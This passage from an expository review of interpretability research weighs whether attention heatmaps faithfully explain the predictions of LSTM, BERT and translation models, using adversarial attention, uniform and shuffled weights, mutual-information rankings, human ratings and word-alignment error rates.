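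This variation is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about the task from one model's heatmaps. It doesn't make any single heatmap unfaithful, since two models may rely on different sentences to reach the same label. The problem also extends to transformers. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) compares 100 equivalent versions of CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, trained to classify journalistic texts. In the two short texts it examines closely, every token had some importance when the explanations from all the versions were combined.

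### One adversary for every input

For the adversarial test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model to imitate the predictions of the first while attending to different tokens. For each input, its loss was

loss = TVD(y′, y) − λ KL(α′ ‖ α)

Here y and α are the original model's output and attention weights, and y′ and α′ are the adversary's. The first term penalises the adversary for changing the prediction, and the second rewards it for moving its weights away from the original ones. A larger λ increases the reward. The adversary has a single set of parameters for the whole dataset and has to compute its weights like any other model, so this test answers the first objection.

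For each dataset, the table shows the most accurate adversary whose weights have an average Jensen-Shannon divergence above 0.4 from the original weights. The largest possible divergence is 0.69.

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | Average change in output (TVD) | Average divergence of weights (JSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
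| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These models classify about as well as the originals but produce quite different heatmaps. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that adversarial attention exists for LSTM models on some classification tasks, and that this should worry researchers who want one true explanation from a heatmap.

Training the adversary to attend elsewhere also added little to the difference between its outputs and the original model's. For comparison, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained imitators with λ set to 0, which removed any reward for attending differently. On IMDb, this imitator's outputs differed from the original's by 0.011 on average, compared with 0.014 for the adversary in the table. On SST, the figures were 0.032 and 0.036.

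They dispute how far the weights can move. At the same level of divergence, the trained adversaries changed the output considerably more than the weights that Jain and Wallace found input by input did. In one IMDb example, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several words. The limit was clearer on the Diabetes dataset. When Wiegreffe and Pinter pushed the divergence to 0.646, the adversary's F1 dropped to 0.690, and the weights were hardest to change for patients who had diabetes.

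Dataset size may also matter. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, trained adversaries by the same method and compared their predictions with the original ones. The squared correlation was 0.99 on IMDb and AG News but only 0.64 on 20 Newsgroups, which has about 1,400 training texts. They attributed the lower correlation to the small number of examples.

Researchers can read the same results in opposite ways. Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in output against the divergence of the weights. They treated a steep early rise as evidence for attention as an explanation, because it would mean that the weights are hard to manipulate. Most of their curves rose slowly at first, which they accepted as some evidence against it. In their joint talk, Jain and Wiegreffe also read the steeper results less favourably, arguing that the changes in output are small throughout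 and that the weights vary a lot between random seeds anyway.

The trained adversary has its own drawback for the single-input question because it is a new model with its own hidden states, whereas Jain and Wallace kept the original model and changed its attention weights. If the original highlights "brilliant" and the adversary highlights "performances", each heatmap could correctly describe its own model. The experiment shows that accurate predictions on a dataset do not require one particular pattern of attention, but it does not show whether the original model depended on "brilliant" in this review.

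### Giving the weights to a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test checks whether the highlighted words are useful on their own. They replaced the BiLSTM with a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that here processes each word without information from neighbouring words. They then trained the MLP to classify texts using attention weights taken from another model and fixed for each text. The table gives the F1 scores.

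| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the MLP itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The MLP performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, on all four datasets. With the BiLSTM's weights, it also outscored a BiLSTM with equal weights, though only barely on SST. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that trained attention isn't arbitrary and captures something about the importance of words that holds beyond one model.

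The MLP usually performed poorly with the adversary's weights. IMDb gives the clearest evidence, because the adversary was itself a good classifier there, with an F1 of 0.905. Its weights gave the MLP an F1 of only 0.700, compared with 0.863 for equal weights. The comparison is less fair on Diabetes, where the adversary's own F1 had already fallen to 0.690. Anemia was the exception, as the adversary's weights worked as well as the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few informative words decide these cases, which makes the useful weights hard to replace. This adversary had in fact stayed closer to the original.

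The IMDb result probably occurred because the adversary could attend to an uninformative word whose hidden state held information from the rest of the review. The MLP received only the word itself, which gave it no useful information.

So the test shows that the original model's heatmaps tend to highlight words that help predict the label, but it doesn't show that the BiLSTM used those words in the same way. If a person highlighted the most telling words in each review, those highlights would probably guide the MLP well too, although they would have no connection to the BiLSTM. The weights may also carry some context into the MLP, because the BiLSTM computed them after reading the whole text. For instance, it could have given "good" less weight after "not".

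The adversary also gives reason to be cautious about heatmaps in general. It has the same architecture as the original and nearly the same accuracy, yet its heatmap highlights words that are of little use by themselves. Training can even hide a model's reliance on a particular token. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which a penalty on attention to gendered words removed them from the heatmap, but the classifiers kept using them.

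### Do high weights mark informative hidden states?

Even if hidden states mix words together, attention might still be a good guide to the hidden states themselves. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) tested this on eleven of the datasets that Jain and Wallace used, with three encoders and three kinds of attention.

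They ranked the hidden states of each text by attention weight. They then put all the top-ranked hidden states from the test set into one group, all the second-ranked ones into another, and so on. For each group they estimated the mutual information with the model's output, which is how much one learns about the output by knowing the hidden state:

I(H; Y) = Σ p(h, y) log₂ [p(h, y) / (p(h) p(y))]

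The sum runs over all combinations of a hidden state h and an output y. Hidden states are long lists of numbers that rarely repeat exactly, so Wen and colleagues sorted them into 50 to 200 clusters and used the cluster as h. Finally, they ranked the groups by attention and by mutual information, and compared the two rankings using a version of Kendall's tau that penalises mistakes near the top more heavily.

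The BiLSTM with additive attention had the highest average tau, at 0.92. Across all three encoders, tau averaged 0.80 for additive attention and 0.45 for dot-product attention. When Wen and colleagues froze the BiLSTM's hidden states and trained a new additive attention layer on them, tau stayed the same or rose slightly on every dataset. When they fixed the attention scores and retrained the rest of the model, tau fell by between 0.07 on SNLI and 1.70 on the first bAbI task. They concluded that the attention layer learns to find the informative hidden states.

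The ranking was less reliable when the weights were close together. Wen and colleagues replaced softmax with a variant that tends to produce more uneven weights, and tau rose or stayed the same for 85 of 99 combinations of model and dataset. A reader should therefore not make much of the difference between two words weighted 0.051 and 0.049.

This result favours attention, but it concerns averages over a test set. Suppose the model predicts "positive" for half the reviews, and the top-ranked hidden states fall into two clusters that match the predicted label in 90% of reviews. Their mutual information with the output is 0.53 bits. If the second-ranked states match in 80% of reviews and the third-ranked in 70%, the values are 0.28 and 0.12 bits. Attention ranks the three groups in the same order as mutual information does, so tau is 1. But in 10% of reviews, the most heavily weighted hidden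 state falls in the cluster for the label the model didn't predict, and tau doesn't show which reviews these are.

Mutual information also measures what someone could predict from a hidden state, which may differ from what the model used. A BiLSTM can store the gist of a review in many hidden states, including some that get hardly any attention weight. Even a method that perfectly identified the important hidden states would not show which words were important. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis links the output to the attention layer's input, not to the original text.

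They trained adversaries for seven classification datasets with Wiegreffe and Pinter's loss, and tau fell by no more than 0.09. The models still gave more attention to informative hidden states, even though the weights had moved to other words. Together with the poor MLP scores, this suggests that an adversary's heatmap can correctly show which hidden states are informative but still be misleading about the words.

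When Wen and colleagues tried to train such adversaries for question answering and inference, their method did not produce different attention weights. The weights may be harder to replace on these tasks, which give the model a second text to compare with the first. But one failed method is weak evidence that no adversary exists, and Jain and Wallace did find alternative weights for many individual inputs on the same datasets.

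### Why predictions stay stable when the weights shift

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, explain this stability by looking at what a classifier learns about each word in training. Their main model has no encoder, so a word has the same vector h wherever it appears. It therefore also has two fixed scores for the whole corpus:

attention score: e = (q · h) / r

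polarity score: s = θ · h

Here q is the learned query, θ is the output layer's vector, and r is a scaling factor that the researchers choose. The polarity score measures how strongly the word pushes the output towards positive or negative. The output is the average of the polarity scores, weighted by attention, as in the earlier formula for the logit.

Sun and Lu worked out how training changes these scores. Words that occur mainly in positive texts gain positive polarity, words from negative texts gain negative polarity, and neutral words stay near zero. For the attention score, the change at each step is proportional to

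r (q · θ) π + |q|² ρ

plus a third term that acts much like the second. The quantity π is positive for positive words and negative for negative words, while ρ is positive for both. Both are near zero for neutral words. With a moderate r, the second term makes positive and negative words alike gain attention, so the heatmap looks sensible. With a large r, the first term takes over and pushes positive and negative words in opposite directions.

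Their experiments matched this. On SST with r = 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With r = 100, positive words had lower scores than neutral ones, so a heatmap would have highlighted neutral words more than the words that made a review positive. Accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%.

This is because when a large r makes the attention weights nearly equal, the model compensates by learning larger polarity scores. Suppose that in "a dull film" only "dull" has a nonzero polarity score, −6. With the weights from the earlier example (0.09, 0.67 and 0.24), the output is about −4. A model with equal weights gets the same result if it learns a score of −12 for "dull". This may also be why equal weights did so well in Wiegreffe and Pinter's baseline.

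Polarity also limits how much changing the weights can affect the output of a single trained model. A weighted average lies between its lowest and highest values, so if a review contains only negative words, no choice of weights can make the output positive. If the words conflict, changing the weights can change the label. For example, if two words score 6 and −6, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an output of 2.4, and swapping the weights gives −2.4. A label that stays the same when the weights change may therefore only show that the words have the same polarity.

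Sun and Lu also varied r with an LSTM as the encoder. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Scaling factor r | SST, no encoder | SST, LSTM | IMDb, no encoder | IMDb, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 55.5 | 87.7 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 | 88.2 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 89.2 | 87.8 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 88.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 89.3 | 88.4 |

A tiny r exaggerates the differences between attention scores, so nearly all the weight tends to go to one token. Accuracy then fell almost to chance without an encoder, but it barely changed on IMDb with an LSTM, probably because one hidden state can hold enough information about the whole review.

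Without an encoder, a word's attention weight and polarity score together explain single predictions, but the weight alone can be misleading. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative. With an LSTM, a word's hidden state changes with its context, so its attention and polarity scores are no longer fixed across the corpus.

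## Does the answer depend on the task?

Most of the tests described so far used models that classify a single text, and Vashishth and colleagues suspected that this had skewed the debate. They argued that attention weights explain a model's output when the model compares two texts or writes a new one, but not when it classifies a single text. If so, Jain and Wallace's negative results and the studies that found grammatical patterns in attention could both be correct.

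They supported this with a short proof that attention in single-sequence models is a kind of gate, and with experiments that altered attention on all three types of task. The effect differed greatly between the types, but much of that difference probably comes from how their pair-sequence models pass information to the classifier, rather than from the tasks.

### Equal, random and shuffled weights

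For single-sequence tasks, Vashishth and colleagues used reviews from SST, IMDb and Yelp, and AG News articles on business or world affairs. For pair-sequence tasks, they used two inference datasets (SNLI and MultiNLI), the CNN questions and three bAbI tasks. Their recurrent models translated English to German on Multi30k (image descriptions) and News Commentary.

They altered the attention weights in three ways:

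- Uniform: every token gets the same weight.
- Random: every token gets a random number between 0 and 1, divided by the sum of these numbers.
- Permuted: the model computes its weights as usual, and the researchers then shuffle them among the tokens.

They imposed the uniform and random attention weights either from the start of training or only at inference, when a trained model makes its predictions. They permuted the weights only at inference, because their software could not train a model while shuffling them. Only the changes at inference test how much an existing model relies on its attention weights, but these changes also give later layers inputs unlike those used in training.

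The table shows results for models with additive attention. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on the two translation datasets, where they are BLEU.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform from training on | Uniform at inference only | Permuted at inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.4 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| IMDb | 90.7 | 89.9 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| AG News | 96.4 | 96.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| Yelp | 66.7 | 66.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |
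| SNLI | 75.7 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | 61.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 | 33.5 |
| CNN | 63.4 | 32.6 | 7.5 | 8.6 |
| bAbI 1 | 96.1 | 51.7 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| bAbI 2 | 95.8 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 27.5 |
| bAbI 3 | 92.8 | 44.4 | 30.7 | 26.1 |
| Multi30k | 31.3 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Random weights gave much the same scores as uniform ones. The same was true of a second model for each type of task, with one exception. A hierarchical classifier lost 3.0 points on Yelp when trained with random weights, but only 0.7 with uniform ones.

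Training with uniform weights lowered scores by about 0.5 points on average over both classifiers and all four single-sequence datasets. Vashishth and colleagues report an average relative loss of 0.1% on these tasks in their text, but their tables imply about 0.6%. The relative losses they report for pair-sequence tasks (49.5%) and translation (51.2%) match their tables, so the loss is still much larger on those tasks than on single-sequence tasks.

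A classifier can learn to do without attention, but one trained with attention makes some use of it. Uniform attention weights at inference lowered the classifiers' scores by 3.9 points on average, and permuted weights lowered them by 4.2. The hierarchical model lost 10.7 points on Yelp when its weights were shuffled.

### Does being a gate rule attention out as an explanation?

The proof that attention scales hidden states up or down like a gate starts from a common form of gated layer:

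h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X))

Here f transforms the input X, g computes a score for the gate, σ squashes that score to a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry. Vashishth and colleagues let f leave the input unchanged, use the additive attention score for g, and replace σ with softmax. The gate then multiplies each hidden state by its attention weight. In the other two types of task, the score also depends on a second text or on the decoder's state, so they say that attention does not reduce to a gate there. They conclude that the weights in single-sequence tasks "do not reflect the reasoning behind the model's prediction".

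The algebra treats attention weights as gates, but ordinary gates open and close independently, whereas softmax weights must add up to a fixed total. The bigger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't show that gates are uninformative. If a gate lets through 85% of one hidden state and 5% of each of three others, that is a fact about how the model produced its output. In the earlier four-token example with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the weights act as gates, and swapping the first two weights sharply lowers the probability.

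The same reduction works for pair-sequence models on a single input. In their additive score, v · tanh(W₁hᵢ + W₂q), the query q is the last hidden state of the second text, so W₂q is constant for a given premise and hypothesis, like the constant vector inside the tanh of the single-sequence formula. The weights on the premise therefore act as a gate, just as the weights on a film review do. A different hypothesis would produce a different gate, which matters when explaining the whole task, but a heatmap shows the weights for only one premise and hypothesis.

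Some question-answering models use explicit gates. In *Gated-Attention Readers for Text Comprehension*, Dhingra, Liu and colleagues (2016) multiplied a document's hidden states by vectors computed from the question, so that each word's representation depended on the question. Gating can therefore be used in tasks with two texts.

Jain and Wallace used the same attention formula with an averaging encoder and with a BiLSTM, and the weights agreed much better with gradients when they used the averaging encoder. Changing the encoder should not help if gating is the reason attention fails on text classification.

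Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, ran a more direct test. They suspected that shuffling does little in LSTMs because the hidden states are so similar. They measured this similarity as conicity, the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all T hidden states in the text:

conicity = (1/T) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

A conicity of 1 means all the hidden states point the same way. For ordinary LSTMs, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across the datasets tested, while random vectors scored between 0.02 and 0.30. On IMDb, training the LSTM with a penalty on conicity, but the same attention formula, lowered conicity from 0.69 to 0.08 and accuracy from 89.5% to 88.5%.

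Shuffling the attention weights changed the new models' outputs substantially, but it hardly affected the ordinary LSTMs on several datasets. The new models also put more attention on words that mattered for the prediction. To identify these words, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a generator for each classification dataset to pick out a small set of words from which the model could still predict the label. On IMDb, these words received 47% of the ordinary model's attention and 76% of the new model's.

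The attention layer was a gate in both cases, so similar hidden states explain the weak results better than gating does. They may also explain some of the difference between task types. In the ordinary LSTMs, the hidden states' conicity averaged 0.63 on the eight single-sequence datasets and 0.51 on the six pair-sequence datasets.

### What uniform weights remove

On SNLI, uniform weights cut accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about what guessing among three labels would achieve. Accuracy drops this far because the classifier in the pair-sequence model of Vashishth and colleagues, as in that of Jain and Wallace, receives only c, the weighted sum of the first text's hidden states. The second text affects only the attention weights, so it cannot influence the prediction once those weights are fixed.

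Suppose a made-up story in the style of bAbI reads: "Sandra went to the garden. Daniel went to the kitchen." The hidden state is (1, 0) for "garden", (0, 1) for "kitchen" and (0, 0) for the other eight words, and the model answers with whichever place has the larger entry in c. If the question is "Where is Sandra?", attention might put 0.8 on "garden" and 0.1 on "kitchen", so c is (0.8, 0.1) and the answer is "garden". For "Where is Daniel?", the two weights are swapped and the answer is "kitchen". With uniform weights, c is (0.1, 0.1) for both questions, so the model has to give the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong.

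Uniform weights thus turn the SNLI model into one that reads only the premise. For each premise in SNLI, people wrote one hypothesis per label, so the premise alone gives no information about the label. No model could be expected to beat 33% accuracy from the premise alone, with or without attention.

Vashishth and colleagues also tried a variant in which the hypothesis encoder starts from the final state of the premise encoder. It also fell to 33.9%. The hypothesis encoder now receives information about the premise, but information about the hypothesis still reaches the classifier only through the attention weights.

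Question answering is a further check, because a passage can reveal something about the answer. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on passages paired with random questions, so the models had to guess the answer from the passage alone. The table compares their results with those for uniform weights.

| Dataset | Uniform weights from training on | Passage only | Question only |
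|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 1 | 51.7% | 53% | 18% |
| bAbI 2 | 48.4% | 86% | 17% |
| bAbI 3 | 44.4% | 60% | 22% |
| CNN | 32.6% | 38.3% | 25.6% |

The first two columns are close on bAbI 1 and fairly close on CNN, as expected if uniform weights delete the question, but they are far apart on bAbI 2 and 3. Kaushik and Lipton used more elaborate models that go over the passage several times, and these may extract clues that a plain average loses. The main point doesn't depend on this partial match, because it follows from how the model computes c.

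Guessing from the passage also explains why the CNN score is 32.6% when the model trains with uniform weights but only 7.5% when they are introduced only at inference. The first model can learn which names in an article tend to be answers, while the second has learned to rely on the question and can't use it at inference.

In text classification, by contrast, uniform weights remove no text, since the average still includes every word's hidden state. Comparing the 0.5-point loss on reviews with the 42-point loss on SNLI means comparing a model that lacks learned weights with one that lacks half its input.

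A fair comparison would need a pair-sequence model in which both texts reach the classifier by some other route. The loss would probably be much smaller then. The 2015 paper that introduced SNLI reported about 78% accuracy for an LSTM model without attention, which gave the classifier one vector for each sentence. That is slightly better than the 75.7% reached here by the model with learned attention.

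Two other designs that do use attention would also allow a fairer test, because uniform weights would blur the two texts without deleting either. The attention baseline in *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language-understanding tasks, joins each hidden state of one text to a weighted sum of the other text's hidden states. It does this for both texts and gives the classifier a vector for each. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) uses a simpler design for inference, in which the premise's vector serves as the query for the hypothesis and vice versa.

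The attention weights still matter in the model that Vashishth and colleagues tested. Information from the second text reaches the prediction only through them, so the model's predictions depend on them heavily. This may also be why Wen and colleagues failed to train adversaries for inference and question answering, if their models had the same design. An adversary that attends elsewhere must still carry the whole content of the second text in its weights. But this dependence comes from the choice of architecture, so it doesn't show that inference as a task requires attention.

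The translation result means something different because uniform weights prevent the decoder from drawing on different source words at different steps. The decoder still has the average of the source sentence's hidden states, its own state and the previous word. On Multi30k, a model trained this way kept two-thirds of its BLEU score (20.9 of 31.3). Bahdanau and colleagues' comparison system without attention also scored about two-thirds as much as their full system.

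On News Commentary, the model kept less than a third of its BLEU score. Its sentences are usually longer than image descriptions, and an average of many hidden states probably preserves less about each word. These losses are much better evidence than the SNLI result that a task benefits from learned attention. The near-total drop to 1.9 BLEU when uniform weights replace the learned ones only at inference is less informative, because the decoder had never trained on such averages.

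### Can a task need attention while the weights rank tokens badly?

Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention is not an explanation if the model doesn't need it. Even when the model does need it, attention may not be an explanation, because a model can depend on weights that rank the tokens poorly.

The table lists the loss from training with uniform weights alongside two measures of how well attention agrees with gradients: the mean Kendall's tau of Jain and Wallace, and the mean Pearson correlation that Mohankumar and colleagues found for ordinary LSTMs. Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the scores rather than their order, so a few tokens with large scores count for more than hundreds with tiny ones.

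| Dataset | Points lost with uniform weights | Kendall's tau | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 1.0 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.71 |
| IMDb | 0.8 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| SNLI | 41.8 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.58 |
| CNN | 30.8 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| bAbI 1 | 44.4 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| bAbI 2 | 47.4 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 3 | 48.4 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The correlations do not rise with the losses, although they should if a task's need for attention made attention a good ranking. They are generally lower on question answering than on these two sentiment datasets. SNLI has about the same tau as the film reviews, even though its loss is at least forty times as large.

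The numbers come from three separate sets of models, which matters most for bAbI 2 and 3. On these tasks, the model from Vashishth and colleagues was over 90% accurate, while Jain and Wallace's reached only 48% and 62%, and the one from Mohankumar and colleagues only 40% and 48%. The low correlations there may just come from models that never learned to find the evidence. All three groups reached similar accuracy on CNN and bAbI 1, so those two rows are more trustworthy. The sentiment datasets also differ from one another. On Amazon reviews, the Pearson correlation was 0.43, lower than on CNN.

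Attention on question answering looks better in erasure tests. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's cumulative erasure test. On several datasets they had to remove a large share of the hidden states before the model's decision changed, but on question answering it changed sooner. These models tend to attend to the answer itself, which usually appears in the passage, and can't give the right answer once it is gone. The highest attention weight can therefore fall on the word that matters most even when the weights rank the other 760 words of a CNN article poorly.

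Vashishth and colleagues' evidence that attention agrees with other measures of importance also concerns only the top of the ranking. For each input, they removed the most heavily weighted token, i*, and separately a random one, r. They then compared how far each removal moved the output p:

ΔJS = JS(p, q₍ᵢ*₎) − JS(p, q₍ᵣ₎)

Here q is the output after the removal and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. On pair-sequence and translation tasks, removing the top token had a much larger effect than removing the random one. On single-sequence tasks the difference was small, even when the two tokens' attention weights were far apart. The first result is good evidence that the darkest word on a question-answering heatmap affects the model's output, but it isn't evidence about the second or third darkest.

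Decisions don't always flip quickly in tasks with two texts either. Mohankumar and colleagues tested paraphrase detection on pairs of questions from Quora. Decisions changed late, and the Pearson correlation between attention and gradients was only 0.19. They suggest that the model has to go through the whole sentence to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

The concentration of the evidence may therefore matter more than the number of texts. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy define a type of classification problem in which the output depends on a small but unknown segment of the input. Finding a place name in a bAbI story fits that description, as does finding a mention of diabetes in a discharge summary. The diabetes task uses a single sequence, and the model's positive predictions in Jain and Wallace's experiments were sensitive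 to shuffling the attention weights.

### What did human raters make of the heatmaps?

Vashishth and colleagues also asked people to judge heatmaps from IMDb and bAbI. For each dataset, they mixed 100 examples with the original weights and 100 with permuted weights. The annotators decided whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely with one another (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was above 0.8 on both datasets).

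| | IMDb, original | IMDb, permuted | bAbI, original | bAbI, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

On both datasets, the original heatmaps looked sensible and the shuffled ones looked meaningless, but shuffling ruined the predictions only on bAbI. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning on pair-sequence tasks but does not explain its predictions on single-sequence tasks.

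The ratings alone can't support that conclusion, because they measure plausibility. The evidence about faithfulness comes from the change in accuracy, and random guessing would be correct on half of the IMDb reviews but on fewer of the bAbI questions, which have several possible answers. Shuffling the attention weights on bAbI also scrambles the only information the classifier has about the question.

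Shuffling the bAbI heatmaps sometimes left relevant words on top by chance, and the model was then correct in 43% of cases, compared with 19% when the top words were irrelevant. On IMDb, the corresponding figures were 79% and 85%, so relevant top words did not help. Only 22 shuffled heatmaps from bAbI and 12 from IMDb had relevant top words, but the results suggest that the bAbI model did depend on having its weight on the right words.

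On IMDb, the stability may simply reflect how much evidence a review contains. One example from Vashishth and colleagues calls the film "terrible", the acting "lame" and the writing "so bad". Sun and Lu's polarity scores imply that moving attention weight from one of these words to another should not change the label.

In another example from Vashishth and colleagues, the reviewer calls a film great and adds that it is "too bad" that there is no home video. The model gave the most weight to "great", "too" and "bad". They take this as a sign of gating, since the highlighted words express opposite sentiments. A simpler reading is that the model gave the most weight to words with strong sentiment, whether positive or negative.

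Raters in the study by Mohankumar and colleagues were less impressed by ordinary attention on pair-sequence tasks. For each example, they chose which of two heatmaps better explained the prediction, the one from an ordinary LSTM or the one from a model trained to have diverse hidden states. They preferred the second model's heatmap in 72% of Yelp reviews and 62% of SNLI pairs, but in 88% of Quora pairs and 99% of examples from bAbI 1. This does not contradict the 98.5% rating, because an ordinary heatmap can be acceptable by itself and still lose a comparison. But some of the ordinary heatmaps were odd. On the Quora pairs, punctuation made up 11.6% of the tokens and received 23% of the attention.

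### Does the split hold for transformers?

Vashishth and colleagues repeated the permutation test on transformers. They adapted BERT to single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks and trained the original transformer design for translation on a larger English–German dataset. They then shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers. Performance fell substantially on all three types of task, including text classification.

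They explain this by saying that the gating proposition does not cover self-attention, because the query in self-attention comes from another token in the text. This keeps the theory consistent, but it means the division between single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks does not carry over to transformers. Shuffling the attention weights can do little harm to a recurrent network but make BERT fail on the same kind of task, so the architecture matters at least as much as the task.

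BERT also handles two texts differently, receiving them as one sequence with a marker between them. Each token can attend to tokens in both texts, so no single set of attention weights is the only link between a premise and a hypothesis.

The drop in performance is weak evidence that a BERT heatmap explains a prediction, because shuffling the weights in layer after layer sends information to the wrong places. Vashishth and colleagues reason similarly about translation. Shuffling did the most damage at the decoder's first step and in the attention that links decoder to encoder, where it "almost stops the flow of information".

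Hassid and colleagues gave BERT-like models constant attention patterns, which had a smaller effect than shuffling. Constant patterns preserve regularities such as attending to the previous word, which shuffling destroys. Both tests show whether a model depends on its attention layers, but neither shows whether the most heavily weighted words in a particular text decided the output.

### How later papers took up the split

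Researchers soon began to include the division into task types when they described the debate. In 2020, Tutek and Šnajder, in *Staying True to Your Word*, cited the finding that attention is replaceable in single-sequence classification as a sign that it may not be all a model needs. *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020) and its follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), both treat single-sequence and pair-sequence models as separate designs. In their pair-sequence models, the attention weights again depend on an encoding of the second text. Mohankumar and colleagues used the same design, and their classifier likewise receives only the weighted sum of one text.

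Reviews mostly accepted the conclusion. Bibal and colleagues report that one 2021 survey of attention models cited Vashishth and colleagues to say that the answer can differ between language tasks, and that another 2021 survey noted the extension to several tasks. In their own review, Bibal and colleagues repeat that attention "appears to be an explanation" when the task involves a second text, but they do not mention that uniform weights remove one of the two texts.

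Bastings and Filippova don't discuss this problem either. They agree that findings from text classification may not generalise to tasks where attention is crucial. As evidence they cite the drop in translation quality when attention weights are made uniform, which is the sounder part of the evidence. But they add that even in translation, where attention heatmaps were first used, a 2019 study found that gradient-based and similar methods matched source words to their translations better than attention did.

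## How does attention fare in translation, summarisation, clinical coding and inference?

For some tasks, people have recorded which input words belong with an output. Bilingual annotators have linked words in German sentences to words in their English translations. Professional coders have marked the passages in hospital records that justify a diagnosis code, and annotators of inference data have highlighted the words that make a hypothesis follow from its premise. Researchers can compare an attention heatmap with these annotations without changing the model.

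Such a comparison measures only plausibility. Researchers in translation and clinical coding have therefore also tested faithfulness, and the two kinds of test sometimes give different results.

### Word alignments in translation

To compare attention with word alignments, researchers usually link each translated word to the source word with the largest weight. In a transformer, they first average the weights over the heads of one layer. They then compute the alignment error rate (AER):

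AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

Here A is the set of links taken from the model, S is the set of links the annotators were sure about, and P is S plus any links they considered possible. Suppose the annotators drew four links, all of them sure, and three of the model's four links are among them. The error rate is then 1 − (3 + 3)/(4 + 4), or 25%.

Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, used this measure to compare attention with saliency, a score based on gradients. If wᵢ is the vector that represents source word i at the model's input, the word's saliency for the translated word t is

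saliency = (∂p(t) / ∂wᵢ) · wᵢ

Gradients at a single point can be erratic, so the researchers also averaged the saliency over 30 copies of each sentence, with random noise added to the word vectors. The table gives percentage error rates for German-to-English translation on 508 sentence pairs. The models had to produce the reference translation because that was the one the annotators had aligned.

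| Architecture | Attention | Saliency | Smoothed saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

Smoothed saliency beat attention in all three architectures, but unsmoothed saliency was worse than attention in the LSTM and much worse in the transformer. Smoothing the attention weights in the same way usually made them worse. GIZA++, a program built for word alignment, had an error rate of 21.0%.

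Ding and colleagues also point out a limitation of attention that is apparent without alignment scores. The decoder computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word, so the heatmap is the same for every candidate, even when two candidates correspond to different source words. The heatmap therefore can't explain why the model chose one over the other. Saliency can differ between candidates because it is computed from the probability of a particular word.

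However, a lower error rate doesn't prove that saliency is more faithful. In one example, an older version of saliency that ignores signs gave the German word "nur" (only) a high score for the English word "should". The signed version showed that "nur" had made "should" considerably less likely. The reference translation leaves "nur" out, so the link counts as an alignment error even though "nur" influenced the model. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because alignments are ambiguous. They suggest simpler tasks with clear answers, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

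### How attention can misalign words and still be informative

Ghader and Monz asked in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) whether attention's departures from word alignment are errors or desirable. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, argue that many of them are useful to the model. They studied the attention between the decoder and the source sentence in a six-layer German-to-English transformer.

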